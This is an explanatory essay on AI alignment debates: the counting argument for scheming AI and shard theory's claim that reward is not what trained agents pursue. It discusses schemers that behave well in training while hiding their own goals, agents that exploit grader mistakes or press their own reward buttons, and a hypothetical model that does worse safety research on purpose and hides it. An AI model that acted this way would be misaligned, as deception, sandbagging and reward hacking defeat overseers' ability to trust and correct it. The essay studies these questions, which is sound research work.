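His remarks about goals need the same care. Belrose and Pope quote his description of an AI with a goal slot and a separate engine, but in that passage he is describing a picture found in "some analyses". Elsewhere in the report he calls it "a very open question" whether AIs will work like that, and he suspects even somewhat superhuman ones will be messier. He also thinks this messiness might make training less likely to turn an AI into a schemer, which is fairly close to what his critics believe.

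Huemer is easy to misread in a similar way. In a footnote, Belrose and Pope quote him as saying that the dominant response to the paradoxes is probably to declare the principle of indifference false. He is reporting what others think, and his own response is to restrict the principle. Belrose and Pope describe his position correctly in the main text, but a reader who saw only the footnote would think he rejects the principle.

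The quickest protection is to read the paragraph after the numbered list, where authors tend to say what they think of the argument they have just set out. If the author doesn't hold the argument, it also helps to ask who does. For the counting argument, Carlsmith points to Hubinger among others. Hubinger set out to show that deceptive alignment is the default outcome in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk whose transcript he posted in 2022 under the username evhub. His argument needs a separate restatement, based on his own words.

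## Checking whether a reply meets the claim, with the answers to Belrose and Pope

The second step is to identify which premise each reply in the record contradicts, and check whether the other side held that premise. A reply can be true and still fail to refute an argument, because nobody held the premise it contradicts or because the argument doesn't depend on that premise.

A short comment under Belrose and Pope's essay is an easy first case. The essay says that evolution only needed to produce creatures that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet. The commenter found this remarkable, since fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. The comment disputes a claim that Belrose and Pope did make, but they made it in their fallback section on goals. Birth rates have no bearing on their main argument, the parallel with overfitting.

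Evan Hubinger's reply is aimed at the overfitting parallel itself.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions. He thinks they should have counted the ways of producing a function's outputs, such as computer programs or settings of a network's weights. Many different programs can compute the same function.

Hubinger turned the objection into a puzzle about whether a learning system, given a finite set of points on a straight line, will find the line or just memorise the points. The faulty argument is that the system will memorise, because there is only one way to implement a line but many ways to memorise the points, since a memoriser can do anything everywhere else. Belrose and Pope would reject the step from "more ways" to "more likely". Hubinger accepts that step but rejects the claim that there is only one way to implement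 a line, because a programmer can write the line program in many ways, or take the shortest version and keep adding comments that do nothing.

Hubinger weighed programs against each other using the universal prior, which assigns a probability to every possible program before any data comes in. This prior can be defined using a computer that can run any program and reads its instructions from a tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance that the tape starts with a particular n-bit program is 2^-n, because all n bits have to match. A 6-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/64 and a 16-bit program a weight of 1/65,536. Shorter programs get more weight without any added rule favouring them. Predicting with this prior is called Solomonoff induction.

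A toy case with made-up numbers shows what this does to the puzzle. Suppose every program is exactly 20 bits long.

- The instructions for the line take 6 bits, and the computer ignores the other 14. That leaves 2^14 = 16,384 programs that produce the line.
- Storing the points takes 16 bits, and the last 4 bits determine the outputs everywhere else. That leaves 2^4 = 16 programs that memorise.

The line programs outnumber the memorisers by 1,024 to 1. Counting functions instead favours memorising by 16 to 1, because all 16,384 line programs compute the same function, while the 16 memorisers all behave differently away from the points and so count as 16 functions. The probability of memorising is therefore 16/17, or about 94 percent, if the functions are treated as equally likely, but 16 in 16,400, or about 0.1 percent, if the programs are. The commenter who answered the puzzle in cipher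 made the same point, that having many programs is part of what makes a function simple.

Both sides agree that networks mostly generalize, so both reject the overfitting argument, but they reject different steps. Belrose and Pope accept that overfitting networks are more numerous but deny that this makes them likely. Hubinger denies that they are more numerous when programs or weights are counted. If the overfitting argument fails only because of a miscount, we can't infer anything about schemers from the parallel, because a correct count might still favour them. One of the essay's authors objected that the overfitting argument was supposed to be unsound. Hubinger answered that he knew this, but that an argument that fails by misusing the mathematics is no guide to arguments that use it properly.

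That answers the parallel, but it only removes an objection to counting schemers and doesn't supply a count of them. When a critic complained that Hubinger's symbols only made vague intuitions look rigorous, Hubinger compared the mathematics to a proof-checker, which catches faulty steps but can't establish whether the assumptions are true. He wasn't trying to work through the full case for deceptive alignment in that thread.

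Hubinger also wrote that the essay's reasoning didn't correspond to any well-defined mathematical object, but this objection was weak. A defender pointed to the sentence where Belrose and Pope say that SGD doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the training data and that a network can represent. A network on a digital computer can represent only finitely many functions, so giving them equal probabilities is well defined. A critic who otherwise sided with Hubinger accepted this.

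### Whether the correction carries over to neural networks

One of the authors saw no reason to expect conclusions about idealized computers to hold for neural networks, and said the essay had avoided them for that reason. SGD doesn't read programs off a random tape. No real computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, and the weights the prior gives depend on which machine reads the tape. On the EA Forum, Belrose wrote that she did not have Solomonoff's prior in mind when she talked about simplicity, and that she was researching the sense in which networks favour simple functions.

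This counter-reply is that a result about programs doesn't apply to networks, but Hubinger only partly held that it does. He agreed that Solomonoff induction is wrong in many ways as a model of deep learning. He said he had used it because it is easy to reason about, and that people should replace it with the manageable prior closest to deep learning. In much of the thread, an author attacks the universal prior and Hubinger denies that his objection depends on it. He eventually told that author he would stop responding because they didn't seem to be reading what he wrote.

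They also disagreed about whether the universal prior involves indifference. The author said that giving shorter programs more weight is a substantive assumption, the kind indifference is supposed to avoid. Hubinger replied that the prior assumes only that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. His derivation is correct, but indifference about bits is one choice among several, as indifference about endpoints was in Bertrand's paradox. Someone still has to argue that it suits neural networks.

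For overfitting, there is a decent argument that it does. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. If simple functions have far more settings than complicated ones, training will tend to find them first. In a footnote to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner cites evidence that the volume of settings that compute a function predicts well how likely SGD is to find it. One commenter used the same idea to explain why larger networks generalize better, a fact Belrose and Pope had presented as a failure of counting. A larger network has more candidate functions, and a process biased toward simple ones can find an even simpler one among them.

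Nobody has done the calculation for scheming. Turner agreed in his memo that counting functions was the mistake, and said that anyone repairing the argument would have to estimate how much of the volume of weight settings leads to scheming and how much doesn't. He considered this much harder than counting functions, since it requires knowing how many ways a network can implement each function. Hubinger had said he would be happy to count over weights, but that people don't understand them well enough to do it effectively. Turner therefore didn't see how Hubinger's earlier arguments could have been about weights. If they were about the universal prior instead, he thought they were even weaker than counting functions, which at least has something to do with networks. He invited proponents to publish the better arguments and considered the matter settled until they did.

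The demand is fair. "Case closed" is fine as a verdict on the counting argument, but without an estimate of the volume, the count supports neither the essay's figure of 0.1 percent nor a high one.

Twice in the thread, the discussion came close to something both sides could have worked on. In one case, an author guessed, with 40 to 50 percent confidence, that the dispute depended on the word "algorithm". The author thought Hubinger might believe that there are objective facts about which algorithm a network is running, that such algorithms resemble circuits or programs more than networks, and that one can count them. The author rejected all three beliefs and said it would be progress just to have Hubinger confirm that he held them. This is a good way to look for a crux, because it gives the opponent something specific to correct.

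In the other, the author named a mathematical tool, the neural network Gaussian process, which describes what extremely wide networks compute when their weights are random. Hubinger called it exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, though he warned that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties. The author told him to go ahead and make the argument, but Hubinger had already said he would stop responding.

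John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, did sketch a positive version. He argued that networks generalize because they find compact solutions, and that a general-purpose ability to search for ways to reach a goal is compact, so training might produce it. An author asked for a rigorous definition of "search". Wentworth replied that nobody understands search well enough to define it rigorously, or networks' biases well enough to make the argument formal. He also doubted that search is a compact solution for current kinds of network and expected most of the danger to come from different ones, so his version is mainly about future systems.

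### Was it a straw man?

A critic called the essay's counting section a straw man, arguing that no serious version of the argument gave all goals equal probability. Earlier writers had talked about "bits" and "complexity", which suggests they were weighting goals by how much information it takes to specify them.

The defence quoted Hubinger's 2022 talk, in which he compared an AI that shares its designers' goals to Christ. In his comparison, an AI that looks up what its designers want is like Martin Luther consulting the Bible, and a schemer is like Blaise Pascal, who behaves well because he expects punishment otherwise. He said there is essentially one Christ, several Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything in the long run. He called this a counting argument.

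The transcript of Hubinger's talk doesn't support a confident claim that he was counting functions, or that he had clearly ruled it out. "One Christ" sounds like counting functions, because a single function corresponds to a great many weight settings. When a sceptic in the thread pressed him on this, Hubinger answered that in the talk he was explaining an argument at a very high level. Someone later pointed to an exchange in the talk in which he was asked whether "model space" meant a network's behaviour or its actual weights. He said that the two don't match one to one but are pretty close, and that he usually meant one or the other. Even the critic who made the charge described the talk as very hand-wavy.

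One of the authors replied that the essay attacked a steelman, a stronger version of the argument than its supporters had given. The author said that counting functions at least makes it obvious why there might be more schemers, whereas the claim that more weight settings lead to scheming is empirical and could easily turn out to be false.

A charge that a reply misses the claim needs to name who holds each version of the argument. Wentworth thought the essay basically succeeded against a mediocre version that people commonly present. That simple version also appeared later, in the online resources for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explain why an AI might pursue something other than what its makers trained it for with the line "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." The essay is a fair reply to that sentence but a poor account of what Hubinger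 believes, which he is best placed to judge.

### Carlsmith's defence of hazy reasoning

Carlsmith's hazy argument is that schemers have substantial probability unless we can explain why training won't produce them. His reply, also posted under the EA Forum copy of Belrose and Pope's essay, separates two objections to this argument. One is that the same reasoning would have led people to expect overfitting, so it must be unreliable. The other is that we already know enough about SGD to say it disfavours schemers.

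Carlsmith answered the first by extending his restaurant example. Bob lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and he ate out on Saturday. Without knowing Bob's tastes, Carlsmith gives a "hefty" probability to Chinese food. The city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and Bob went out the week before and played golf. Someone using the same hazy reasoning would have favoured the cinema and been wrong. Carlsmith doesn't think this should change the restaurant estimate much, because people who spread their probability widely out of ignorance will often give a lot of it to things that don't happen.

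The attack on the hazy argument works only if it was a mistake to take overfitting seriously in advance. Carlsmith denies that it was, arguing that someone who knew all about the philosophical problems with indifference, but had no data on neural networks, shouldn't have been very surprised if SGD had overfitted. Another commenter added that people put a lot of thought into techniques that avoid overfitting, so its absence today doesn't show that they were wrong to expect it.

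Bob's taste in food is fairly independent of his taste in leisure, though. Overfitting and scheming are more closely related, because both concern how models trained by the same method behave on inputs they weren't trained on, as Turner points out in his memo. If Bob ignored the larger number every time someone watched him choose, a sensible observer would stop using numbers to predict his choices. The overfitting example should probably lower confidence in hazy counting more than the golf example suggests, but not to zero.

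Carlsmith found the second objection more interesting. It would be like learning that Bob once hunted for Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants. But a critic who makes this objection has to name the property that SGD prefers and schemers lack, and Carlsmith hadn't yet heard a good candidate. If the property is behaving similarly in training and afterwards, a schemer arguably has it, since it pursues the same goal throughout. If the property is simplicity, schemers might do well because their goals can be very simple. He also doubted the essay's parallel argument that simplicity predicts overfitting, because a network that fits its training data and then switches to giving one constant answer didn't seem simple to him.

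He also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer, what is the probability that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass? Nobody designed the town to be fair, as people design dice, yet it is tempting to suspect everyone equally. This is a good objection to Belrose and Pope's claim that the principle is false in general, and the essay does not answer it.

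In a follow-up, Carlsmith explained why he wanted Belrose and Pope to focus on their evidence about SGD. Even if counting is enough to worry someone who knows nothing about SGD's biases, active evidence against schemers could make schemers seem quite unlikely overall. He would then care much less about who was right on the principle of indifference.

### Who conceded what

Nobody in the first round gave up their main conclusion, but several people gave ground:

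- **Hubinger** agreed that counting over functions doesn't work. He also said that he has no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks, and that many of the assumptions could be wrong.
- **Turner** agreed with Hubinger that weights are the right thing to count, and that nobody can yet do it well.
- **One of the essay's authors** accepted reasoning from the probabilities with which engineers actually set a network's starting weights. The author wouldn't call this a counting argument, because it doesn't use indifference, but allowed that the difference might be a matter of words.
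- **Carlsmith** granted that hazy reasoning would have given overfitting significant weight.

These concessions show more agreement than the tone of the thread suggests. Hubinger, Turner and the author all accept that the biases of real training matter and that counting functions won't reveal them. They still disagree about how worried to be in the meantime.

Part of the remaining disagreement was about which AIs each writer had in mind, and a reply about one kind of AI may not meet a claim about another. In his memo, Turner argues against the idea that scheming will appear in a model that has only learned to predict text and then had light training on human ratings. He explicitly leaves out systems that people deliberately train to act on their own. Hubinger wrote that deceptive alignment is unlikely in models that have only learned to predict text, and that he worries most about what comes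 after. Carlsmith assumes a superintelligent AI that has trained on long tasks and understands its situation.

### The reviewer who changed a vote

During LessWrong's annual Review in the winter of 2025 to 2026, one reviewer disliked a lot about the essay but thought it might deserve a "very grudging +9" because its core point was so important and underappreciated. The reviewer had read Hubinger's and Wentworth's corrected arguments and wrote that they might be right. But simpler goals should surely be more likely than others, the reviewer argued, and so it was unclear why the choice should be treated as a random draw from a huge set. The reviewer then asked what the correct argument looks like.

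One user answered that the reviewer already had a counting argument, because weighting each goal by its complexity produces one. The reviewer asked what the counting adds if the weights determine the answer. Counting works for lottery tickets because every ticket has the same chance. But if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, a person can be confident that its bias is close to 60 percent, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong. The user replied that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their probabilities, and that most goals are misaligned under every reasonable weighting.

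The reviewer cited a 2023 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin randomly in only a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. A huge number of strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the AI learned the intended one. The user still held that unwanted ways of generalizing vastly outweigh the wanted ones. The reviewer asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out everything deep learning does successfully, such as assistants that follow instructions in languages other than the one used for their instruction training.

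Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, gave the answer that changed the vote. He said that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. Far more programs start with "The goal is" and continue with any word in the dictionary than start with "The goal is helpfulness". "The goal is" is also a shorter string, and whatever random bits come next can serve as the goal. Neither view implies that networks should fail to generalize, so he thought Belrose and Pope were wrong about that.

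In this version, whether schemers outnumber honest programs depends on whether it takes more bits to specify the intended goal or to build the machinery for scheming. If specifying the intended goal takes 10 of a program's 20 bits, the other 10 are free, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 honest programs. Suppose a schemer needs 7 bits of instructions for playing along until it can pursue its own goal, and any setting of the other 13 bits gives it a goal. There are then 2^13 = 8,192 schemers, eight times the number of honest programs. If playing along takes 13 bits instead, there are only 2^7 = 128 schemers, an eighth of the number of honest programs. Nobody has measured how many bits either one takes in a real network.

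Carlsmith had written that the extra thinking that scheming requires seems more important to him than the simpler goals it allows, which points towards the second case. Byrnes argued that the machinery should matter little, because the question is about powerful AIs. If an AI is already assumed to be able to plan far ahead and deceive people, he argued, those abilities shouldn't count against scheming. He accepted that deception takes extra computation, since a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story, but thought this evidence against scheming might be tiny. I think the most useful crux in the exchange is how much extra computation scheming takes for an AI that is already capable of it.

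Byrnes also explained why the coin experiment doesn't settle the question. If an AI is scheming, almost any goal is compatible with good performance, because giving the right answers is then the best way to achieve the goal. The AI in the video game was far too limited to scheme, and he wasn't sure scheming was a good way to think about today's language models either. If scheming is ruled out for other reasons, he would agree that counting provides negligible evidence for doom.

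The reviewer cut the score to +1 and admitted to an unstated assumption that networks favour solutions that are quick to compute. The reviewer had accepted that a better counting argument exists but still rejected the simple one, so a reader who sees only the new score might mistake the change for a complete reversal. In another thread that day, the reviewer called Byrnes's comment really educational and continued to criticize a popular essay for suggesting that any AI that passes the training test is as likely as any other.

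### The post of May 2026

The LessWrong post of May 2026 went back to Bertrand's paradox and added a comparison with maps. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and the share of dangerous AIs likewise depends on how a person lays out the possibilities. The author wanted people to argue about the process that selects AIs instead of that share.

One commenter defended the counting argument by counting the ways of laying out the possibilities. Almost all of them, the commenter argued, give friendly goals a tiny share unless somebody builds in very specific information. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection. The commenter then made the argument more concrete by considering every possible setting of an enormous network's weights and looking only at the settings that produce a superintelligence. The commenter expected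 a vanishing fraction of those to be friendly.

The author thought this was a more reasonable starting point and answered with an example from biology. Most DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce blobs of brain, and hardly any would produce legs. Yet evolution made legs common among intelligent animals. Nobody knows how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill people.

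By the end, the commenter and the author mostly agreed. The commenter compared counting to noticing a growing mole, which is a reason to see a doctor but doesn't replace the examination. The author agreed that counting should provide some evidence, and noted that this might depart from Belrose and Pope. The commenter, in turn, thought that almost all the work lies in figuring out how the details of training change the starting estimate. They still disagreed about whether a person in deep ignorance should assign a probability at all. The commenter offered an imaginary bet, a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity against one cent if it doesn't, and said that anyone who would take it has an implied probability. The author accepted that their own bets would imply some probabilities, but was reluctant to bet near 50 percent.

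### What recent models can and can't settle

In 2024 these arguments were mostly about systems that nobody had built. Newer models give people more behaviour to examine, but a single finding may be weak evidence about scheming. This could be true even if a developer discovered that its model did worse work on safety research than on equally hard tasks of other kinds, and that the model hid this from its users.

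That would be evidence that training can produce a model that hides what it is doing, which is one part of scheming, but it wouldn't be evidence of the rest. The model might quietly do a bad job because it objects to the work. That would be a serious problem, but it needn't involve a long-term plan to gain power.

Good behaviour is hard to interpret too, because a schemer would also behave well if it thought people were testing it. Researchers disagree about how often models recognize tests. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), by someone who builds alignment tests full time, argues that the leading models are not very aware of being evaluated, and that people sometimes mistake other behaviour for consistent awareness.

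Even an undisputed schemer wouldn't show that the counting argument is valid, just as seeing Bob in a Chinese restaurant doesn't show that he chose it because there were so many Chinese restaurants. In his critique of the essay, Matthew Barnett had suggested another way schemers could arise, which is that the way people train AIs, including the data they use, could reward schemers over honest AIs. Belrose replied that she saw no need to address this without a concrete proposal. If training did reward scheming directly, schemers could be common even if they made up a small share of the possible AIs. And if researchers never found a schemer, that wouldn't refute Carlsmith's hazy argument, since it only gave the possibility substantial weight.

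To test the counting argument itself, researchers would have to change the number of goals compatible with good performance, keep everything else about training the same, and check whether schemers become more common as the number rises. Finding or not finding a schemer in one company's model doesn't do that, but it can provide some evidence about what current training favours, which is the evidence Carlsmith had asked for.

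## Turning a disagreement into predictions, with shard theory's claims about reward

The third step is to ask what the two sides would predict differently. A reader picks a system and a situation, then writes down how each side would expect the system to behave. If the predictions differ, somebody can check who is right. If they match, the two sides may be arguing about words or about who deserves credit.

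Shard theory needs to be turned into predictions because its broadest claims fit almost anything an AI might do. In the introduction to a podcast interview with Quintin Pope, who started the theory with Alex Turner, Filan (2023) asked whether superhuman AI will ruthlessly optimize for one thing or have a mishmash of desires that different situations activate. Neither picture is specific enough to be proven wrong. The theory's narrower claim, that a trained agent does not aim at reward, is easier to turn into predictions.

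### What shard theory claims

Turner and Pope's example is a baby who drinks juice. The taste of sugar triggers reward in the baby's brain, and the reward strengthens whatever led to the drinking. After enough repetitions the baby has a "juice shard", which pushes it towards juice, rather than towards reward itself, in situations like those where it got juice before.

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who was not on the shard theory team, summarized the theory in nine theses:

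1. An agent is best understood as a collection of shards.
2. Most shards care about things in the agent's picture of the world, such as juice, and not about raw sensations or reward.
3. Active shards influence plans by making "bids" to a planner, in ways that past reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what a trained agent pursues.
5. Shards that pursue a goal strategically in all situations end up in control.
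6. An agent's values depend heavily on the path its training takes, and relatively little on the design of its network.
7. People can reliably shape those values by varying when they give reward.
8. Researchers don't need to treat an agent's learning the "wrong" goal as a separate problem, because a flawed reward can still produce good values.
9. The theory is a good account of how humans form values.

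Chan warned that he was probably misrepresenting the team in a few places, so anyone who takes a prediction from his list should check it against the team's own posts. He had reservations about all nine theses, including that nobody had defined a shard precisely enough to find one in a network. Another critic complained that shard theory isn't a hypothesis, because many machine learning researchers already assume that networks are just sets of heuristics.

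Theses 1 and 5 show why the vagueness matters. A defender can explain an agent's inconsistent behavior by saying that different shards are active at different times, and its consistent behavior by saying that one strategic shard has taken over. To make a prediction, the defender would have to say beforehand when the takeover should happen.

Thesis 4 is more definite because Turner defined his terms. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", meaning for its own sake and more than other things. He did expect intelligent agents to have a weaker, secondary concern with reward, which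 people who know only the post's title tend to miss.

### Why reward acts on what the agent did

Turner's argument starts from the way reinforcement learning changes a network. In a basic policy-gradient method, each action leads to this update:

parameter change = learning rate × advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

In symbols, Δθ = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s), where θ stands for the network's weights and α is a small number that sets the step size. The advantage, A, is how much better the result was than a baseline, such as the average result. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to increase the probability of action a in situation s.

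Suppose a cleaning robot has a single adjustable number, z, and puts a piece of trash in the bin with probability 1/(1 + e^−z). When z is 0, that probability is 50 percent and the gradient for binning the trash is 0.5. If the robot bins the trash, with an advantage of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, z rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of binning trash rises to about 52.5 percent. If the robot had instead left the trash on the floor, with an advantage of −2, the gradient would have been −0.5 and z would have risen by the same 0.1.

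Reward affects the update only through the advantage, which can enlarge, shrink or reverse the update. The formula has no term for what the robot was trying to achieve, and the robot doesn't need to detect the reward or know that it exists. An action the robot never tries gets no update of its own, however much reward it would have earned.

Engineers often train language models with GRPO, a method in which the model answers the same question several times. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a version with five answers, where a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of five is correct, the average is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.6/0.8 = 2 and each wrong answer has −0.4/0.8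 = −0.5. If all five are correct, the model has earned the highest possible reward, but every advantage is zero, so the training process discards the group because it provides no training signal.

In the same experiment, the reward depended only on the final answer, but training also moved the model towards the style it uses in its "thinking" mode. A likely cause is that responses in that style tended to have higher advantages. This is a change in style, not goals, but it fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever happens to accompany success.

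*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) explains the idea by distinguishing direct from amortized inference. An agent that uses direct inference calculates each time which action would bring the most reward. An agent that uses amortized inference skips that calculation and produces responses that training has stored because they worked in the past. Policy-gradient methods train amortized agents, and shards would be the stored responses.

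The formula refutes the idea that reward automatically becomes an agent's goal, but it doesn't prove that an agent won't care about reward. Turner describes two people eating pizza. One was thinking about friends and the nearby pizza shop, the other about how rewarding the pizza would be. Reward can strengthen either way of thinking, and the second person becomes more of a reward-seeker. We therefore still need to know what the agent was computing when it acted.

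Turner's original post said that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before the reward, but he revised it in November 2022, noting that this isn't true in general. The update makes an action more likely by changing whichever weights affect its probability, and these may not be the weights that contributed most to producing the action the first time.

### The selection argument

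Chan agreed that reward isn't always an agent's target, but he expected sophisticated AIs to pursue it or something close to it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning selects for agents that get more reward on their training tasks.
2. On a narrow set of tasks, many goals go along with reward perfectly.
3. As the tasks become more varied, fewer goals do.
4. Training therefore tends to replace agents that pursue imperfect substitutes with agents that pursue reward directly.

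A robot trained in one room might do well by heading for the bin, whether or not it cares about trash. That strategy would often fail across a hundred different buildings.

Turner had already answered a simpler version of this argument. He pointed out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most of what humans want is something else. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

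Chan's third premise is a good reply to the red objects, since more varied tasks would include goals of other colours. But if the grader, the process that assigns the reward, never makes a mistake, varied tasks don't separate getting reward from doing each task as intended. If it does make mistakes, an agent that exploits them gets more reward than one that does the tasks as intended. The strength of the selection argument therefore depends a lot on how many mistakes graders make and how often agents find them.

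Steven Byrnes pointed out in the comments under Chan's summary that programmers won't want an agent that cheats its reward, and will redesign the training if they see one. Chan called this a decent objection, but asked how the programmers would know when to step in. If they watch a second measure of performance, he argued, the whole process will select for agents that do well on both measures. Turner replied that stopping a run is very different from reinforcing behaviour within it. Even if the programmers train 12 agents and keep the best one, they apply at most log2(12), or about 3.6 bits, of selection, far less than training itself applies.

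*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts both main claims in Turner's post as true and important, but would state them more narrowly. The title points to a gap in Turner's case, which is that even if an agent doesn't pursue reward, the people who build it may keep choosing whatever methods produce more reward.

### The glitch that training never finds

Further down the same thread, Turner and another commenter tried to work out what they disagreed about. The commenter accepted that SGD can't detect how an agent will behave outside training. But agents that learn to score highly in an Atari game usually still do fairly well from a new starting position, so the commenter argued that agents would very plausibly keep maximizing reward after training, or at least something highly correlated with it.

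Turner replied that agents often don't maximize reward even during training. For example, they die in video games and miss expert tricks. He then imagined a StarCraft glitch that gives an agent a million points of reward for performing 300 precise actions in a row. An agent that maximized reward would use the glitch, but training can't reinforce a sequence the agent never performs.

Turner didn't calculate the odds, but if we assume the agent has a 10 percent chance of choosing each correct action, its chance of getting all 300 right is 0.1^300, or 10^−300. Over a billion games, the expected number of successes is 10^−291, so more computing power would make no practical difference.

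Turner added that unlimited time might not help either, because an agent tends to settle into strategies that already work and to experiment less. If the chance of finding the glitch is 1/4 in the first game and halves with each game after that, the chances add up to 1/2, so the agent has at most a 50 percent chance of ever finding it.

The result depends heavily on the 10 percent chance of each correct action. At 99 percent, the agent would complete the 300-action sequence in about 5 percent of games (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). An agent that plays at random will never be that accurate, but one that has read about the glitch and understands it might be. Before reinforcement learning begins, language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, including writing about tests and how people cheat on them. The StarCraft example is therefore much weaker evidence about a language model than about AlphaStar,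 the game-playing system Turner had in mind.

The example also works only against a strong claim. The commenter's argument required agents to get a lot of reward in familiar situations, which they can do while missing a bizarre glitch. The commenter eventually admitted to being unsure what they and Turner disagreed about. Turner asked what exactly people were predicting when they said that training selects agents to maximize reward. He thought that after enough exceptions, such as those for limited exploration and difficult tasks, the hypothesis no longer predicted that agents would maximize reward even in training. Asking this question in the first comment would have shortened the exchange.

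Another comment in the thread contains two estimates: a 2 to 5 percent chance that agents end up making decisions primarily on the basis of a close stand-in for reward, such as the number in the computer's reward register, and about a 60 percent chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. Saved copies of the thread omit the commenter's name, but the estimates are almost certainly Turner's. The same person later wrote the StarCraft comment, which calls reward "policy-gradient-intensity", and a comment signed TurnTrout, Turner's username, uses the same odd phrase elsewhere in the thread. Since he thought agents would more likely than not care about reward to some extent, evidence of a little reward-seeking would not refute him.

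### Writing the predictions down

The two sides can now be set against each other:

| Situation | If reward mainly builds other goals | If training produces reward-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| An agent could press its own reward button instead of doing its task | It declines | It presses the button |
| An agent believes that its grader and its user want different things | It usually follows the user or its old habits | It usually follows the grader |
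| An agent gets more reinforcement learning on more varied tasks | Its beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour little more than before | They affect its behaviour more and more |
| Agents become more intelligent | They keep goals that formed early in training | They drop those goals in favour of reward |

The prediction about the button comes from Turner, who argued that an intelligent agent that cares about putting trash away will leave the button alone because it will realize that pressing it would train it to press buttons instead. The predictions about intelligence come partly from a commenter on *Team Shard Status Report*, who said that if shard theory is false, smarter models should stop pursuing the substitutes they learned early on. A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *What should we think about shard theory*, expected this to happen because smarter networks might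 form a correct concept of reward itself, but thought the theory would describe networks well until then.

The other entries are inferences from the two arguments, and neither Turner nor Chan stated them in these words. A reader should mark them as inferences, just as they would mark premises added in a restatement, and ideally ask both participants whether they accept them.

### How the claim narrowed

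On 18 September 2023, Turner added a note to his post limiting it to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods improve an agent's choices without building a model of the world to plan with. Model-based methods use such a model to predict the results of each action, and an agent that can predict reward and choose the plan with the most of it is much more likely to be a reward optimizer.

Turner's original claim was broader. He wrote, in a sentence still in the post, that he had considered a few model-based set-ups and thought the key lessons applied to the general case. Anyone scoring his prediction should score the original and narrower claims separately. Otherwise an author could improve a poor record by adding a note, or lose credit for an honest correction.

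One critic thought the note made the post irrelevant to the systems that matter. The critic argued that humans plan with a model of the world, as does a language model that has learned to imitate them, so such a system will optimize reward if it is smart and knowledgeable enough. The critic has a point, but GRPO is itself a policy-gradient method that needs no separate model of the world. "Model-free" describes the training procedure, and a network trained this way may still have learned to plan. The note doesn't make clear what Turner would claim about such a network.

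A similar ambiguity came up when Turner challenged Yoshua Bengio about a slide at an alignment workshop. A commenter later suggested that Bengio had meant only that training searches for agents with high reward, which Turner doesn't deny. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had been talking about what trained agents pursue. It helps to ask which claim a speaker means, because the two lead to different predictions.

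In 2025, commenters on a post argued over how much credit shard theory deserved. The post was about a model that learned to cheat even though its training data was correctly labelled. Turner gave himself and Pope "a bunch of points" for having said that an agent's reasons for an action control what it learns from the reward. He thought few others had said so before 2022. A critic replied that work on scheming was already about agents that get high reward for the wrong reasons. Another commenter thought that the good parts of shard theory mostly explained policy gradients to people in AI safety, but that those people had needed the explanation.

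Researchers can't settle by experiment who deserves the credit. But the critic also said that broad claims of novelty obscure the most interesting scientific question, which is how much the path of training affects the result. Researchers can study that by training the same network on the same tasks in different orders.

### What newer models do

The best recent evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. A model that tries to please its grader behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader.

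They trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, because it might have treated new information in a prompt as false or as part of a test. One copy of the model gets documents in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and the users prefer another. A second copy gets documents with those preferences reversed. If each copy writes code the way its own grader prefers, the model is sensitive to what it thinks the grader wants.

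The researchers needed a conflict between two parties because their first attempts, which used only one, had failed. When a model learned that one authority liked a certain style, it tended to generalize that preference to other authorities. The researchers then tested the improved method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

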